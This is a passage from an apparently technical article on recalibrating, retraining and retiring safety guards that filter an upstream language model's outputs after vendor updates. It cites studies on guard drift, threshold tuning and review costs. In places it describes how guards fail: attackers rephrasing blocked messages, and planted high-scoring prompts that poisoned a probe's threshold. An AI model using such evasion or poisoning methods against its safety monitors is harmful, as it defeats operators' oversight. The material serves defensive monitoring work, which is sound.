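A version indicator avoids choosing a weight. Let z be the guard's raw value, as in Platt scaling, and let v be 0 for old responses and 1 for new ones. The operator fits

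log(p/(1 − p)) = az + b + cv

All 2,050 responses help determine a, but only the 50 new ones can determine c. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and the guard's values for the new version's responses are all 1.6 too high. Then c is −1.6, and a response with z = 2 has a 60% probability of being harmful instead of 88%. The two sets need the same proportion of harmful examples, or weights that make up for the difference, because otherwise c would partly reflect how the operator chose the samples. Adding a constant also can't help the guard detect a new type of harm.

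Training on several models helps more with that problem. The operator sends the same prompts to the new version, the old one and a few models from other vendors, then trains the guard on all the responses. This takes more labels, and the guard may still perform poorly on a model it wasn't trained on. In the related task of detecting AI-written text, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that combining several sources of training data did not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar topics and generators.

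With only 50 new labels, it is probably best to re-set the threshold on replayed harmless responses, fit the indicator if anyone uses the probabilities, and wait for more labels before retraining the guard. The 50 responses are also too few for a test. If 25 of them are harmful, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The most similar experiments used more labels. Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 items for each repair attempt and another 300 to test the result. Their repairs succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, but success meant only that the error rates stayed within the tolerance. The share of harmful items caught rose after repair in just 44 of those 79 episodes. The median change was 1.4 percentage points, smaller than the 300-item test's standard error of 3 to 7 points.

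More labels didn't always help. Thirteen episodes still failed after the researchers had used every available item, between about 1,800 and 3,700 labels. In one of these, they retrained the guard itself on 480 examples. The retrained guard caught 6.3 points more of the harmful items, but in four of five runs it also blocked too many harmless ones. After they refitted the probes around it, it met both limits in all five runs. An operator should likewise set the threshold again after every retraining.

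Sangfor's rounds show that 30 real examples can be enough to start from if language models can write thousands more. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter approach, in which a small guard updates itself whenever an input looks unlike its training data. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, the guard did well on new jailbreaks but never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because their wording didn't look unusual. None of these experiments compared different weights for old data or tested a version indicator.

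### When to retire the corrector

A better upstream model may leave the corrector with too little to correct. In *When Do Corrective Features Help?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this question for models that forecast sales, electricity prices and business activity. They left six forecasting models unchanged and trained a small corrector on each one's errors, using six datasets.

Correction helped when a model's errors still followed a pattern that other available information could explain. The average reduction in error ranged from 6% for one of the stronger models to 27% for the weakest. On the business-activity data, correction greatly improved two weak models but left two stronger ones unchanged or made them worse. Giving the corrector more features didn't help when the errors had no pattern left to learn.

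Their system therefore includes "no correction" among its options and picks whichever does best on validation data. Even so, some corrections that passed validation made new forecasts worse. When Wang and colleagues reused the features learned in one period, the later forecasts were typically about as accurate as with newly learned features. But the forecasting models hadn't changed in between, so this doesn't show that the features would still work after a model update.

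An operator can test the same option by comparing the new version's replayed answers with and without the corrector. This matters most for correctors that rewrite answers, because they can make good answers worse. On one set of safety questions, Ji and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Aligner made the answers of three of the 11 upstream models less helpful, though it also made them less harmful.

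Whether to keep a guard depends on how many wrongly blocked answers the operator will accept to stop one harmful one. That number is about six in the running example and 25 for the safer version described earlier, and it would reach 125 if a version wrote only ten harmful responses a day. Before retiring the guard completely, the operator can try a threshold that flags only the most obvious cases, or retire it for only some categories of harm.

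Showing that a corrector is no longer needed takes a lot of data. If reviewers find no harmful responses in a random sample of 3,000, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100 a day. To rule out more than ten a day, they would have to read 30,000 responses and find no harmful ones. Ordinary traffic may also contain few attacks, so the operator should test the unprotected model with jailbreak prompts as well.

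A retired guard can keep scoring responses without blocking them. The operator then has a record of its scores on each version of the upstream model, and can turn blocking back on within minutes if another update makes the model worse.

### Between the alarm and the repair

An alarm doesn't prove that the corrector has become less accurate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms based on classifiers' outputs, but the shifted data consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference data of harmless ones. An alarm could therefore reflect a different mix of prompts rather than a loss of accuracy. While the operator measures the corrector's error rates, it should choose responses that it can easily reverse.

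| Measure | When it suits | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the old snapshot | The vendor still serves it | Doesn't undo changes to filters or serving software behind the same name |
| Tighten the threshold | The corrector misses too much but still ranks responses well | More harmless answers blocked |
| Send more responses to human review | The harm is serious and users can wait | Reviewers' time, and delay |
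| Add a less model-specific filter | The operator has already tested one | A second set of false positives |
| Suspend a feature | The failures come from one subject or function | All users of the feature lose it |

Staying on the old snapshot is usually the best choice when it is available, because the corrector already fits that version. If the old snapshot is unavailable, the consequences depend on the kind of failure.

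In the earlier example, the new version writes 100 additional harmful responses a day, of a new type, and the corrector catches only 20 of them. In total, 120 harmful responses of all types reach users each day. If the operator lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, and the new type's scores follow a bell curve of the same width as the others, the corrector catches 39 more harmful responses a day and 81 get through. But it also blocks about 2,400 more harmless answers a day, or roughly 60 for every additional harmful response it catches.

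The operator could instead send these roughly 2,440 additional responses to reviewers before releasing them. At one minute each, reading them would take about 41 hours a day, which is enough work for six people and would cost about $1,200 at an assumed $30 an hour. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful responses, 85 a day would reach users, nearly the same as with the tighter threshold. Reviewers would block few harmless answers, but 2,400 users would have to wait for theirs.

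Neither measure stops most of the new type. If all of it comes from one feature that writes 2,000 answers a day, suspending that feature would stop the 80 a day that now get through. The service would lose 25 answers for each one stopped, which is a better rate than tightening the threshold gives.

Over-blocking calls for a different response, which is to re-set the threshold on the first day. At the false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's worst case, the corrector in the running example would wrongly block about 15,000 answers a day. Reviewing them all would take 250 hours a day, which is much more work than re-setting the threshold.

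A substitute filter needs testing before an emergency, because even one that doesn't depend on the upstream model can miss the harm that caused the alarm. Ming and colleagues ran eight open guards on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category new to Sangfor's guard, and none had an F1 score above 27.

### Where the comparison with weather holds and fails

Replay is much cheaper than reforecasting. The answers to 6,400 replayed prompts would cost $32 if they averaged 500 tokens and the vendor charged $10 per million tokens. Labelling them all at a minute each would take 107 hours, so labelling limits how quickly the operator can retrain.

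Replay is also less faithful than a reforecast because a user's second message often depends on the model's first answer, whereas the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. When an old conversation is replayed, the later messages may make no sense after the new version's replies. To limit this problem, the operator can replay mostly opening messages, have another model play the user in a sample of longer conversations, and check the results against live traffic.

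A more serious difference is that safety labels, unlike temperature readings, don't arrive automatically. But an operator may be able to manage with few labels. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed guard that learns from reports of its mistakes without retraining. A language model turns the reports into written rules, and the guard uses the relevant ones when it judges a new case.

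LiSA avoids trusting a rule too early by counting the cases that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. Its confidence in the rule is a low percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. At the 5th percentile, a rule with no contradictions gets a confidence of 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.76 after ten. Average F1 over three benchmarks rose from 0.818 to 0.962, and it still reached 0.917 when 20% of the reports had the wrong label.

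However, the simulation reported every mistake the guard made, including every miss. Real users mostly report blocked answers, so an operator relying on complaints would mainly learn rules for blocking less. To find misses, the operator would still need to sample and label responses the guard passes.

Privacy rules can forbid even that. For services where no person may read users' messages, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained separate models on public data to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct. The best predictions let them keep 37.5% to 52.0% of each guard's decisions, with a 15% error rate among those kept. This helps somewhat in deciding which verdicts to distrust, but it is far too inaccurate for measuring a 1% false-positive rate. The results also varied sharply between datasets. When even machines could see only a scrambled code of each message,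 the predictions were little better than assuming that the guard was always right.

Weather services usually know when their model will change, but a vendor's customers may not. An operator can mostly manage without notice, because retraining on a sliding window doesn't require it and the operator can test for changes itself. Still, if the operator detects an update two weeks late, the corrector will have run for those two weeks at error rates the operator didn't choose.

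Unlike the atmosphere, which doesn't react to a forecast, users also react to the corrector. Someone whose message is blocked may rephrase it, and attackers look for wording that gets through. A corrector can therefore become outdated even if the vendor changes nothing. Sangfor, for example, had to add 15 new threats to its guard between April and June 2026. Fixed test prompts help the operator distinguish changes in the users from changes in the vendor's model. If the test results stay the same while live misses rise, the users have probably changed.

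People who adapt to the corrector can also corrupt the data used to repair it. Shire and Kim re-set a probe's threshold on 1,000 stored prompts, ten of which were planted harmful prompts with very high scores. The threshold had to flag about 1% of the set, so those ten raised it to the level of their own scores, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator should keep its reference set where users can't add to it and, as Sangfor does, have a person confirm new examples before training on them.

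The hardest difference to remove is that harm, unlike temperature, isn't a single measured quantity. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether an answer on medication is dangerous, and the right judgment may depend on who is asking. In Sandoval and Topcu's data, the labelling model and the human reviewers disagreed on 7% to 8% of items. For an operator trying to hold a false-positive rate at 1%, this disagreement can be larger than the effect of the update.

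Weather services fit separate equations for temperature, wind and rain. An operator can likewise write a separate policy for each category of harm, with examples of borderline cases, and have two people label a sample to measure how often they disagree. Labels remain usable only while the policy behind them stays the same, so if it changes, the operator has to relabel the affected old responses before using them again.
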